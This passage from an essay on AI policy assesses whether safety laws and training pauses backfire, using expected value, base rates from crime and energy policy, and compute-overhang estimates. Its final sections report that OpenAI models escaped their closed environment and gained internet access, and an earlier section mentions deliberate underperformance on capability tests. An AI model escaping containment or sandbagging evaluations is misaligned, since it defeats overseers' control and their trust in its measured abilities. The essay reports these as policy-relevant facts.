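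The law could still backfire. Lost staff time alone would not outweigh the benefit, but either the closures or the theft would. The chance of avoiding both is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, which leaves a 28 per cent chance of backfire.

So this law could backfire, but it is false that it will probably backfire or that it is bad in expectation. People often move between these three claims without noticing, although each can be true when another is false. If the stolen files would cause 50 accidents instead of 20, the expected harm would rise to 10.4 and the law would be bad in expectation, though it would still have a 72 per cent chance of helping. Conversely, a policy with a 60 per cent chance of causing one accident and a 40 per cent chance of preventing ten will probably backfire, but it prevents 3.4 accidents on average.

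Showing that a law will probably work is not enough if its unlikely failures would be very large. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to assessing proposals, warns that the usual ways of stating a range often miss rare and extreme costs.

### Finding the number that matters

The Green Book tells officials to calculate *switching values*, which show how far a number would have to change before a proposal stopped being worthwhile. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) demonstrates this on an imaginary project called Willow, which has an expected net value of £582,000. If its equipment costs 40 per cent more than forecast every year, Willow is still worth £432,000. But if the initial investment rises by 29 per cent, from £2 million to £2.582 million, the net value falls to zero.

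We can do the same for the reporting law. Lost staff time and stolen files together cause 4.4 accidents in expectation, which leaves 5.6 of the law's benefit. Closing the teams would cause 15 accidents, so the law becomes bad in expectation if the probability of closure and its consequences exceeds 5.6/15, or about 37 per cent. The critic's estimate was 33 per cent, so on these figures even the critic should expect the law to help. The margin is small, because 83 per cent for each link would have given 39 per cent and made the law bad in expectation.

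If the law would prevent fewer than 7.4 accidents, about a quarter fewer than its supporters hope, it would also do more harm than good in expectation, even if the side effects stayed the same. That should worry supporters, because HM Treasury finds that proposals typically deliver smaller benefits than officials expect.

Switching values help decide what to investigate. A perfect study could reveal, before the vote, whether the law would lead companies to close their fault-finding teams, with the harm shown in the table. There is a 20 per cent chance that the answer would be yes, in which case the law would cause an average of 9.4 more accidents than it prevented, and the government could drop it. The study would therefore prevent 0.2 × 9.4, or about 1.9, accidents on average. A perfect study of the stolen files would prevent 1.5, and one of lost staff time only 0.4, so research should start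 with the fault-finding teams.

No real study would be perfect. A study that showed only whether managers follow their lawyers' advice would raise the supporter's figure from 20 per cent to at most 40 per cent, barely above the switching value, and would be worth only about 0.2 accidents. If the law's expected benefit of 2.6 fewer accidents comes evenly over ten years, waiting a year for a study gives up about 0.26. The perfect study would be worth that delay, but the one about managers would not, and the government could run it after passing the law.

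### Helpful side effects

All three side effects in the table are harmful, as they would be in most critics' lists. Suppose there is also a 30 per cent chance that foreign companies read the published reports and fix the same faults, preventing 8 accidents. That adds 2.4 to the expected benefit and raises the net effect to 5.0. The switching value for the fault-finding teams rises from 37 to 53 per cent. The chance of backfire falls only from 28 to about 25 per cent, because the foreign companies probably won't fix the faults.

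EPA (2024), the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidance on regulation, covers unintended benefits as well as unintended costs. When the White House budget office proposed that analyses treat such effects the same as direct ones, CEI, a free-market think tank, objected that the difference is fundamental. The distinction may matter for deciding what a law allows an agency to do. But accidents that a policy unintentionally prevents count as much in the total as those it unintentionally causes, so an estimate that leaves out either will be wrong.

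### Side effects with a common cause

So far we have treated the side effects as independent, but a badly run agency might cause two of them. It might punish companies that report faults, which would encourage them to close their teams, and it might guard its files carelessly.

This doesn't change the expected harm, which stays at 7.4, as long as each side effect keeps the same probability and the harms still add up. It does change the chance of backfire. Suppose criminals steal the files only if companies have also closed their teams. The chance of backfire then falls from 28 to 20 per cent, because the theft happens only when the law would have backfired anyway. But the chance of both side effects rises from 2 to 10 per cent, and together they would cause at least 25 more accidents than the law prevents.

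Correlation between side effects makes a policy more likely to backfire when no single side effect is large enough to cause that alone. If a law prevents 10 accidents but has two possible side effects that would each cause 6, it backfires only when both happen. If each has a 40 per cent chance of happening, the chance of backfire is 16 per cent if they are independent and 40 per cent if they always occur together.

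Sometimes the harms can't just be added together. If criminals exploit a fault that the closed team would have found, an analyst could count the accident twice, once under each side effect. A theft could also do more damage than usual when a company has no team left to respond. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models such dependence with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram with arrows from each event to those that depend on it. For the reporting law, arrows would run from "badly run agency" to both the closures and the theft, and we would estimate each twice, once for a good agency and once for a bad one.

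### The objection to invented numbers

Someone could object that these estimates are guesses that look more precise than they are. An official who reads that the law will prevent 2.6 accidents may forget that people made up every input, and an analyst who wants a particular answer can adjust the inputs to get it. The Green Book itself warns that estimating the probabilities of different scenarios can sometimes create "spurious accuracy". Carlsmith's result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent when he tried low and high values for his premises.

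The objection is right about how to present the results. If reasonable people put the chance that companies close their teams anywhere from 5 to 60 per cent, the law's expected effect ranges from preventing 4.9 accidents to causing 3.4. An honest analyst would report that range and admit that it is unclear whether the law would prevent or cause accidents overall.

But an argument without numbers still relies on guesses. Anyone who rejects the law because companies might stop looking for faults has judged that this is likely enough, and harmful enough, to outweigh the benefit. Carlsmith gives numbers because he thinks they convey his view better than a phrase like "significant risk" and make it easier for others to disagree productively. Without numbers, the critic and the supporter of the reporting law might both have called closing the teams a significant risk and never discovered that they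 disagreed mainly about managers.

Even rough numbers can be useful. In the example, the expected sign depends on whether the chance of closure is above or below 37 per cent, so estimates of 18 and 22 per cent give the same answer. People can also revise a guess that they have written down. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends treating expert judgement as a prior and updating it as data arrive. For the managers, a good prior would draw on what companies did after earlier reporting laws.

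## How often policies have backfired in other fields

Governments have passed too few AI safety laws for anyone to estimate how often such laws backfire, but other fields have longer records. A *base rate* is how often something has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the *reference class*. If one in 25 past programmes worsened the problem it was meant to solve, a critic who expects a new programme to do the same needs evidence that it is unusual.

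### Programmes that increased crime

The criminologists Brandon Welsh and Michael Rocque looked for programmes that backfired in *When crime prevention harms* (2014). They started from 15 reviews by the Campbell Collaboration, which compiles research on social policy. The reviews covered 574 studies of programmes for individuals, such as boot camps, drug courts and anti-bullying lessons. Each study measured crime among participants and a comparison group, before and after the programme. Welsh and Rocque counted a programme as harmful if its participants did worse on crime than the comparison group at the latest follow-up and the difference was statistically significant.

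Twenty-two programmes, or 3.8 per cent, met that definition. Of the 645 results in the studies, 61 per cent showed no significant effect and 36 per cent showed a benefit. The comparison groups show roughly what would have happened without the programmes, so the 22 backfired and did not merely have harmful side effects.

The true rate could be lower, because some programmes may look harmful by luck. Under the usual statistical test, a programme with no effect has a 2.5 per cent chance of looking significantly harmful. If 400 of the results came from such programmes, about ten would look harmful.

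The true rate could also be higher, because a small study can easily miss real harm. Scared Straight programmes take teenagers into prisons, where inmates confront them with how brutal life there is. Two of seven studies found significant harm. The other five found no significant effect, but in all five the teenagers who went did somewhat worse than those who didn't go. A review of all seven found that the visits did harm overall. Counting only significant results gives two backfires and five programmes with no effect, which makes the visits look safer than they probably were.

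Thirteen of the 22 harmful programmes operated within the justice system. Of the 19 that worked only with groups or only with individuals, 14 worked with groups, including all four for juveniles. Joan McCord, the criminologist whose work prompted the count, thought that teenagers in such groups reward each other for misbehaving. But many successful programmes for teenagers also work in groups. Welsh and Rocque did not count how many of the harmless programmes in their sample did, so we cannot tell how much working in groups raises the risk.

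Welsh and Rocque also tried to tell whether the harm came from a program's idea or its execution. Five of 32 boot camp studies found harm, and they suspect the idea was partly at fault. Five drug court studies also found harm, but a review of 154 studies found that drug courts reduce reoffending by 12 per cent on average, so they blame the way those five courts were run. This is a guess by elimination, since the original studies gave little detail about how the courts worked. With so many studies, a few could also have found harm by chance.

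### Programmes that changed nothing

Useless programmes were far more common than harmful ones, and not only in crime prevention. Peter Rossi, an American sociologist and a leading evaluator of social programmes from the 1960s to the 1980s, proposed an "iron law" in *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules* (1987) that the expected net effect of any large social programme is zero. He admitted that the iron was "somewhat spongy" and listed successes such as American old-age pensions. He mentioned only a few evaluations in which a programme had the opposite of its intended effect.

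Rossi also proposed the "stainless steel law" that better designed evaluations are more likely to find no effect. Weak studies often credit a programme with progress that people would have made anyway.

*Is it fair to say that most social programmes don't work?*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, examined a widely quoted estimate that 75 per cent or more of rigorously tested programmes have small or no effects, and sometimes negative ones. David Anderson, who made the estimate in 2008, later said the share might be higher. The US Institute of Education Sciences commissioned trials of 90 education programmes, and about 90 per cent of them had weak or no positive effects. 80,000 Hours found Anderson's estimate reasonable for individual projects, although it depends heavily on what counts as working. It guessed that 1 to 10 per cent of projects have negative effects.

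In Hirschman's terms, these results support the futility objection much more often than the perversity objection. They still give some support to predictions of backfire, because harms can easily outweigh a small benefit.

### How people respond to policies

Trials like these compare people in a programme with people outside it, so they mostly don't measure how everybody else responds. Arguments about AI policy usually depend on how companies and governments will respond. Researchers have studied such responses to four other kinds of policy.

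**Car safety.** The Peltzman effect is the idea that safer cars encourage riskier driving. Sam Peltzman found that riskier driving cancelled nearly all of the safety benefit, but a definition quoted in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* says it cancels the benefit only "to some extent". *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) also found some riskier driving, but the protection from the safety devices appeared to "swamp" it. A 2006 literature review by Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid, a Flemish road-safety research centre, concluded that changes in behaviour "sometimes offset" the gains from road-safety measures.

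Researchers still disagree about how well they have measured this offset, and there seems to be no agreed figure for it. Af Wahlberg and Dorn (2024) warn that studies of electronic stability control, which helps drivers avoid skids, may have exaggerated its benefits because they did not account for drivers adapting to the system over many years, or for differences between drivers who chose to buy it and those who did not.

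**Energy efficiency.** Energy economists estimate the offset ratio directly and call it the *rebound effect*. A more efficient car is cheaper to drive, so people drive further, which uses up part of the expected fuel saving.

The estimates grow as researchers include more kinds of response. *The rebound effect in road transport*, an OECD analysis of 76 studies, found that extra driving uses up about 12 per cent of the saving in the short run and 32 per cent in the long run. People also spend the money they save on other things that take energy to produce. *How to Explain the Huge Differences in Rebound Estimates* (Schütt, Jacksohn and colleagues, 2025) pooled 43 studies of households and found an average total rebound of 41 to 52 per cent. Greater efficiency can also make the whole economy grow. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021)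 reviewed 21 studies based on models of whole economies and found an average of 58 per cent.

The estimates behind that average vary widely. One study of Scotland estimated a rebound of more than 130 per cent, which is backfire, while a study of the whole United Kingdom estimated about 30 per cent. Brockway and colleagues attribute most of the difference to Scotland's large electricity exports to England and Wales. When modellers varied their assumptions, the results ranged from about 12 to more than 200 per cent. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that greater efficiency increases total energy use, and economists still disagree about whether he was right. Stern (2025), in *The rebound effect*, notes that some recent studies find a rebound of about 100 per cent, which would mean no energy saving, but thinks these results need confirmation.

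**Policing.** *Displacement* is the movement of a restricted activity to places or actors the restriction does not reach. For example, when police concentrate on a few streets, criminals might move to the next ones. *Crime, place, policy, and politics* (Abt, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) examined 17 systematic reviews of measures aimed at particular places, such as extra patrols, street lighting and cameras, and concluded that these measures do not substantially displace crime to nearby areas, where crime tends to fall as well. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (Telep and colleagues, 2014) found that displacement is uncommon even when the measures cover larger areas.

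CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures* found 69 studies on displacement, and 38 of them showed some form of it. This seems to contradict the point above, but a study can find some displacement even if total crime falls a great deal. A critic could cite the count accurately and still mislead people into thinking that most of these measures failed.

**Climate policy.** *Carbon leakage* happens when one country's limits on emissions cause emissions elsewhere to rise, often because production moves abroad. Of the four, it is the closest to the fear that strict rules will drive AI developers overseas. *The State of BCAs 2025* (2025), from the sustainable development think tank IISD, reports that when one country cuts 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide, emissions elsewhere rise by an average of 13 to 25 tonnes.

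A policy's design affects how much carbon leakage it causes. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed research on schemes in which companies trade permits to pollute, and found that models generally predict some leakage, but less when a scheme covers more of the world's emissions or includes measures against leakage. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, an OECD study of manufacturing in 49 countries, found that stricter climate policy in a country increased the emissions from making its imports. Carbon taxes and permit trading drove the increase, while support for cleaner technology did not.

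| Response | Source | Offset ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier driving in safer cars | Crandall and Graham | Below 1, with no agreed figure | Partial offset |
| Extra driving in efficient cars | *The rebound effect in road transport* | 0.12 to 0.32 | Partial offset |
| Total household energy rebound | Schütt and colleagues | 0.41 to 0.52 | Partial offset |
| Energy rebound across the economy | Brockway and colleagues | 0.58 on average, very uncertain | Probably partial offset, possibly backfire |
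| Crime moving to nearby areas | Abt and colleagues | About 0, or negative | Little offset, and side effects may help |
| Carbon leakage | IISD | 0.13 to 0.25 | Partial offset |

None of these averages is above 1, but most of the rows cover only one kind of response. A policy can provoke several responses, which together may make it backfire even if each alone would only partly offset its intended effect.

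### Why some policies backfire

Scared Straight probably backfired because its benefits were too small to offset its harm. Welsh and Rocque found no real theory behind it beyond a loose idea of deterrence. The prisons ran the visits as planned, so poor execution does not explain the result. James Finckenauer, who evaluated the New Jersey programme, suggested that some teenagers came to admire the prisoners. Others may have taken the visits as a challenge and committed crimes to prove they weren't scared.

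The US Endangered Species Act gave some landowners a reason to destroy habitat. The Act forbids them to damage the habitat of a protected species, which can prevent them from selling their timber. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, so an owner who cuts the trees while they are young can keep the birds, and the restrictions, away. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) studied more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina and found that owners were more likely to cut plots close to known woodpecker colonies, and that they cut the trees there at a younger age.

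On those plots, the law reduced the habitat that woodpeckers could use in future. This doesn't show that the law backfired for the species as a whole, because it also protected trees where the birds already lived.

The owners' response was likely because the law imposed a cost on anyone whose land had the birds it was meant to protect, and owners could avoid that cost cheaply and legally by acting before any birds arrived. The AI incident-reporting law from the earlier sections has a similar weakness, since companies can legally avoid reports by looking for fewer faults.

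### What the counts miss

Fifteen of the 22 harmful programmes that Welsh and Rocque identified appeared only in unpublished work, such as dissertations and government reports, so a search of published work alone would have found seven. The Campbell reviewers look for unpublished studies, but they cannot include studies that nobody wrote up.

Researchers also test very few programmes. Eva Vivalt, who founded an organisation that pools studies of development aid, told 80,000 Hours that perhaps 1 to 2 per cent go through a randomised trial. 80,000 Hours suspects that the rest are worse, since researchers tend to test promising ones. Rossi claimed the opposite in his "zinc law", that only programmes likely to fail get evaluated, because nobody bothers to test one that obviously works. He conceded that nobody could prove this, since the only way to be fairly sure that a programme works is to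 evaluate it.

Whether a study finds harm also depends on how long it follows people. Many crime studies follow people for only six or twelve months, which is too short to detect harm that develops slowly. Early harm can also disappear. Three years after a programme for disruptive boys in Montréal, mothers rated the boys who had taken part as more delinquent than those who had not, but longer follow-ups found no such harm.

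Governments can fill some of these gaps by testing for a side effect that critics fear. Rossi describes American experiments that gave poor families a guaranteed income. Nobody doubted that the payments would raise incomes, so the experiments were mainly meant to find out how much less people would work and whether more couples would divorce. A pilot of the reporting law could likewise measure whether companies search for fewer faults.

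### Choosing a reference class

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that base rates are much use for forecasting AI catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that the reliability of a forecast based on past cases depends on how closely those cases resemble the new one. Insurers can predict car accidents well because they have records of many similar drivers. Human extinction from AI is much harder to forecast because nothing like it has happened. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

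Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that forecasts differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12 per cent, while a quarter of the forecasting specialists gave close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on these forecasts, especially when a policy would heavily burden people who reasonably disagree with them.

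This argument is much weaker when applied to how people respond to regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. Companies moved factories, hid bad news and lobbied for exemptions long before AI, so a forecast that managers will avoid a costly duty has far more precedents than a forecast of extinction. These precedents are imperfect guides, since AI companies may be richer, faster or more mobile than those earlier companies.

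A policy may still fit several plausible reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who observed that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. The reporting law could similarly be grouped with laws that make companies disclose faults, rules that people can avoid by staying ignorant, or social programmes in general. We usually cannot prove that one class is correct, so it is better to try several and see whether the conclusion changes.

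A backfire argument about catastrophe also has to show how the companies' behaviour could lead to one, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies fully to that step. But we can sometimes compare a law's side effects with its direct effect without knowing how likely catastrophe is. Suppose the reporting law leads companies to fix 20 serious faults but also to search less and miss 5 others. If every fault has the same small chance of causing a catastrophe, the offset ratio is 5/20, or 0.25, whatever that chance is. The law backfires only if the missed faults are on average more than four times as dangerous as the fixed ones. We would still need to know the chance of catastrophe to decide whether the law is worth its cost.

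### Why one precedent is not enough

Critics of a policy cite a single memorable failure more often than a base rate. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, complains about the argument that because earlier generations worried needlessly about coffee, we are worrying needlessly about AI. Everyone already knew that some worries turn out to be groundless, so one more example adds almost no information.

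Alexander noticed that he had liked a similar argument on his own side. The argument was that people who dismiss superintelligence might be wrong, as the physicist Ernest Rutherford was when he dismissed the idea of a nuclear chain reaction less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. That example shows only that confident dismissals are sometimes wrong.

The strength of a backfire example as evidence depends on how someone found it. Suppose we do not know whether 1 or 10 per cent of programmes backfire. If we pick one of 574 programmes at random and it backfired, that result is ten times as likely under the higher rate. But a critic who searches all 574 for a backfire will almost certainly find one under either rate, so the example is almost no evidence about which rate is right. The same caution applies to 1a3orn's use of environmental review law as a precedent, because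 1a3orn was looking for rules that had gone wrong.

A precedent is more useful for showing how a policy might fail than for estimating how often policies fail. The woodpecker case is a good reason to check whether people can escape a new law by getting rid of whatever triggers it, though it doesn't show how many laws backfire.

### Combining a base rate with evidence about the case

For the reporting law, we can start with three base rates: about 4 per cent from Welsh and Rocque, and 1 and 10 per cent from the ends of 80,000 Hours' range. We can then update each with hypothetical likelihood ratios.

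The first piece of evidence is that companies can avoid the law by not looking for faults. Suppose 60 per cent of policies that backfire have a weakness like this, compared with 20 per cent of those that do not, so the likelihood ratio is 3. The government then runs a pilot to see whether companies search less. Suppose that, among laws with this weakness, searching falls sharply in 80 per cent of pilots for laws that will backfire and in 20 per cent for laws that will not. A sharp fall then has a likelihood ratio of 4, and no sharp fall has a ratio of 0.25.

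| Starting base rate | After noticing the weakness | If searching then falls sharply | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 11% | 0.8% |
| 4% | 11% | 33% | 3% |
| 10% | 25% | 57% | 8% |

Backfire is unlikely under any of the base rates unless searching falls sharply. If it does, the choice of base rate matters a great deal, because the estimates range from 11 to 57 per cent. People who disagree about which rate to use should then look for closer precedents, such as earlier laws that made companies report their own faults.

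We also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If we had taken the base rate only from laws that people can avoid by staying ignorant, it would already reflect that weakness, and we could not raise the estimate again because of it.

A critic who starts from a 4 per cent chance of backfire needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio above 24 to show that the law will probably backfire. The weakness and a bad pilot together have a ratio of only 12, which raises the chance to one in three. That could still be reason enough to reject the law.

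## Using trends to test whether a pause would cause a later jump

Base rates don't help much in judging a pause in AI development, because governments have rarely stopped a technology and then let it restart. But people have measured AI progress for years, so we can estimate where it was heading before a pause and compare that with what happened afterwards. The best-known backfire argument about pauses depends on this comparison.

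### The compute overhang argument

A *compute overhang* is unused computing power or better methods that developers could apply at once when a restriction ends. Suppose governments ban companies from training larger models for two years, while chips get faster and researchers find training methods that need less computing. When the ban ends, companies can put two years of improvements into one training run, and AI becomes much more capable almost immediately.

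Nora Belrose made this argument in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). One of her three objections to a pause was that it would raise the chance of a "fast takeoff", in which one or a few AI systems suddenly become far more capable and gain immense power.

Zach Stein-Perlman thinks people often overstate the argument. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), he points out that a jump happens only if the policy ends suddenly or companies find a way around it, and if they can then catch up to where they would have been. If they can only resume at their old speed, a two-year pause leaves them permanently two years behind. He thinks companies would partly catch up, but doesn't know how much.

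People who warn of an overhang may mean that AI will end up more capable than it would have been without the pause, or only that it will return to the path it would have followed anyway, but too fast for anyone to adapt. The first claim needs much stronger assumptions. Even if only the second is true, a pause could still backfire if the rapid catch-up does more harm than the delay does good.

### Projecting the path without a pause

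Both claims refer to how AI capabilities would have grown without the pause, which nobody will observe. Trend analysis estimates this growth by fitting a line to measurements from before the policy and extending it, then compares the line with later measurements. Suppose a capability score rises by 15 points a year, stays flat during a one-year pause, and then rises by 25 points the next year. The line predicts a gain of 30 points over those two years, so the score ends 5 points below it. A critic who compared only the yearly gains would correctly report a jump, but AI would still be less capable than it would have been without the pause.

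The starting date can change the answer a lot. The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it finds that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90 per cent faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. A line fitted to the earlier data would therefore predict a gain of 16 points over two years, when the real gain was about 30.

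The extra 14 points are likelier to have come from companies training models to reason at length before answering than from the EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament approved in March 2024. Companies would probably have begun this training without the Act. When progress departs from its old trend after a policy, we need other evidence to tell whether the policy caused the change.

People also see breaks in a trend too early. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a skilled person would take. *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) describes a paper by University of Pennsylvania researchers who argued that this measure was about to level off. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models the same day, and both continued the old trend. If a government had started a pause that week and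 no new models had appeared, the pause's supporters could have cited the paper to argue that the pause had not slowed AI progress.

The choice of measure matters too. METR said in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so a leap beyond that point could look like a plateau. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests monitoring a slowdown with an index like Epoch's, but focused on dangerous abilities such as automating AI research. It warns that companies might deliberately make their models underperform on such tests. Release dates can also mislead, because a company that holds back a finished model seems to have slowed down even if its research has not.

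Comparing a company that pauses with companies that don't can help separate the effect of the pause from other changes at the same time. Suppose all companies have been gaining 15 points a year. In the year of the pause, the company that pauses gains 9 points and the others gain 12. Something that affected the whole industry probably accounts for 3 points of the pausing company's 6-point shortfall, and the pause for the other 3. This works only if the pause does not affect the other companies. The AI Futures Project expects an American slowdown to slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to copy. Comparing the two countries would then understate the slowdown's effect.

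Companies may also react before a policy begins. *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*, a post about the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, suggests that companies would race harder once a ban looked likely. A trend line fitted to the months just before the ban would then be too steep. One reply to the post was that the threat of a ban would make companies more cautious overall, in which case the line would be too flat. It is safer to fit the line to data from before anyone expected the ban.

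### A two-year cap on training

We can estimate the size of an overhang from the growth of its two main inputs. *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (Sevilla and Roldán, 2024) estimated that the computing used to train the most capable models was growing four- to fivefold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Both estimates are more than two years old, and AI now does much more of the research, so they are only a starting point.

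Suppose governments cap training runs at the size of today's largest and lift the cap completely after two years. Without the cap, the largest run would grow about 4.5-fold a year, or about 20-fold in two years. Better methods would make each unit of computing about eight times as useful over the same period. *Effective compute*, the product of the two, would be about 160 times today's level. The table shows what could happen under the cap, with today's values set to 1.

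| Two years from now | Largest run | Efficiency | Effective compute | Compared with no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 20 | 8 | 160 | |
| Cap still in force | 1 | 8 | 8 | 14 months behind |
| Cap ends, full catch-up | 20 | 8 | 160 | Level |
| Cap ends, half the computing available | 10 | 8 | 80 | 3 months behind |
| Cap ends, half the computing and slower research | 10 | 4 | 40 | 7 months behind |
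| Cap ends, faster research | 20 | 16 | 320 | 3 months ahead |

When the cap ends, companies could increase training 20-fold. This overhang equals about 14 months of ordinary progress, or between 11 and 18 months across the ranges in the two studies. It is less than two years because researchers can keep improving their methods under the cap. The jump would take some months, since companies would have to prepare and complete much larger runs than they had attempted before.

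Full catch-up only brings AI back to the old path. For AI to end up above that path, some input must have grown faster because of the pause. One possibility is that staff who could no longer plan bigger runs would work on better methods, as in the last row. Stein-Perlman doubts this because he thinks that researchers do not switch easily between the two kinds of work and that some methods only become useful or discoverable in larger models. A company could also save its training budget for two years and spend it on one enormous run. Critics who predict that a pause will leave AI above the old path should say which input they expect to grow faster, and by how much.

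### Whether a fast return would make a pause backfire

The claim about speed is harder to dismiss. AI safety researchers may learn more from models that are nearly dangerous than from weak ones, and a jump would leave them little time with those models. Belrose also objected that a pause would force researchers to test their ideas on weak models. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* replies that critics assume that they know at what level AI becomes dangerous, that companies would catch up completely, and that lessons from safe models would apply to dangerous ones. It adds that a pause still provides extra time in many cases.

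The amount of time gained depends heavily on where the danger begins. Suppose researchers can learn about the danger from any strong model, meaning one with at least 10 times today's effective compute. Suppose also that companies catch up completely as soon as the cap ends.

| Danger begins at | Danger arrives without the cap | Danger arrives with the cap | Time with strong models, without the cap | Time with strong models, with the cap |
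|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 times today's level | Month 17 | Month 24 | 6.5 months | None |
| 200 times today's level | Month 25 | Month 25 | 14 months | 1 month |

In both cases the cap gives researchers 13 more months with weak models. If danger begins at 40 times today's level, they lose 6.5 months with strong models. For research purposes, the cap then backfires only if a month with strong models is worth more than two months with weak ones. If danger begins at 200 times today's level, the cap does not delay danger, and researchers lose 13 months with strong models. The cap then backfires if a month with strong models is worth more than a month with weak ones, which seems likely.

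So the critics have a good case against a cap that ends suddenly before AI becomes dangerous, if companies can catch up completely. Their case is weaker if companies catch up only partly. If companies had only 40 times today's effective compute when the cap ended, as in the worst row for them in the first table, and AI became dangerous at 200 times today's level, they would reach that level about seven months later than without the cap.

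A government could also avoid the jump by ending the cap gradually. Stein-Perlman recommends a cap that rises over time, or safety tests for large training runs, rather than a cap that ends all at once. If the cap rose no faster than training normally grows, companies would never catch up to where they would have been without it, and there would be no jump. A backfire argument against one kind of cap may therefore fail against another. However, a court or a new government could still abolish even a gradual cap suddenly.

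### Chips and investment during a pause

Companies can catch up after a pause only if chips keep improving and factories keep making them during it. Jeffrey Heninger doubts that this would continue at the old rate. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), he points out that AI developers are among the main buyers of graphics chips and the only buyers of some specialised chips. If they expected the pause to last, they would buy fewer, and chip makers would have less reason to invest. He also expects investors to move their money elsewhere and students to choose other careers. Investment might recover quickly after a pause, but the supply of skilled people would take longer.

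The size of this effect depends on what the pause forbids. Companies need chips to run the models they already sell as well as to train new ones. The simplest version of the AI Futures Project's plan would stop training by making companies use all their computing to serve customers. They would keep earning money and might keep buying chips, which they could use for training once the pause ended. This would cost the companies less than a ban that also stopped sales, but it would create a larger overhang. However, the companies would have no new models to sell, and Stein-Perlman notes that better models attract much of the money and talent behind further progress.

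Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which something external, such as a law or a war, stopped a technology while its main input kept improving. The closest match was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and drivers made little further progress until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, though private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. A jet-powered car took the record in 1963, and speeds rose extremely quickly for two years before progress stopped again, just short of the old trend line.

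In the comments on a copy of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* posted to the forum LessWrong, Heninger added a possible second case. Treaties limited the number of warships between the world wars, and the total tonnage of the US Navy seems to show a pause and then a fast return. The Italian navy may show the same pattern, but the navies of the other great powers do not. Even the American case is weak evidence, because the approach of another war gave the country a strong reason to build ships regardless of any earlier pause.

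Heninger concludes that an overhang is possible but should not be our default expectation. His search is good evidence that a clear overhang is rare among technologies in general. It is weaker evidence about what follows a pause, because he does not say how many of his graphs include an external pause. If only a few do, we can learn little from the lack of a clear overhang among them.

He also argues that bans rarely end completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year, scientists met at Asilomar and replaced the halt with strict guidelines. The rules have loosened since, but they are still stricter than before 1974. Supporters of an AI pause can use this precedent against the overhang argument, but it won't reassure people who fear that a temporary pause would become permanent.

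### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both recently stopped or delayed some training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused part of its training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment. Axios reported that this pause lasted two weeks. In September, another OpenAI model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models again. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

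These pauses are too short to test the overhang argument. If scores on Epoch's index rise 15 points a year, a complete two-week halt would set them back about 0.6 points. Epoch's score for one older model, OpenAI's o1, differs by 0.4 points between two editions of its tables, so revisions could hide most of the effect. The overhang would be just as hard to see. If training compute normally grows 4.5-fold a year, two weeks of growth adds only about 6 per cent to the largest run. Nobody could tell from the index whether OpenAI lost those two weeks, caught up completely or overshot its previous trend.

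Anthropic's delay is longer. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off *pretraining* its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. He said that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

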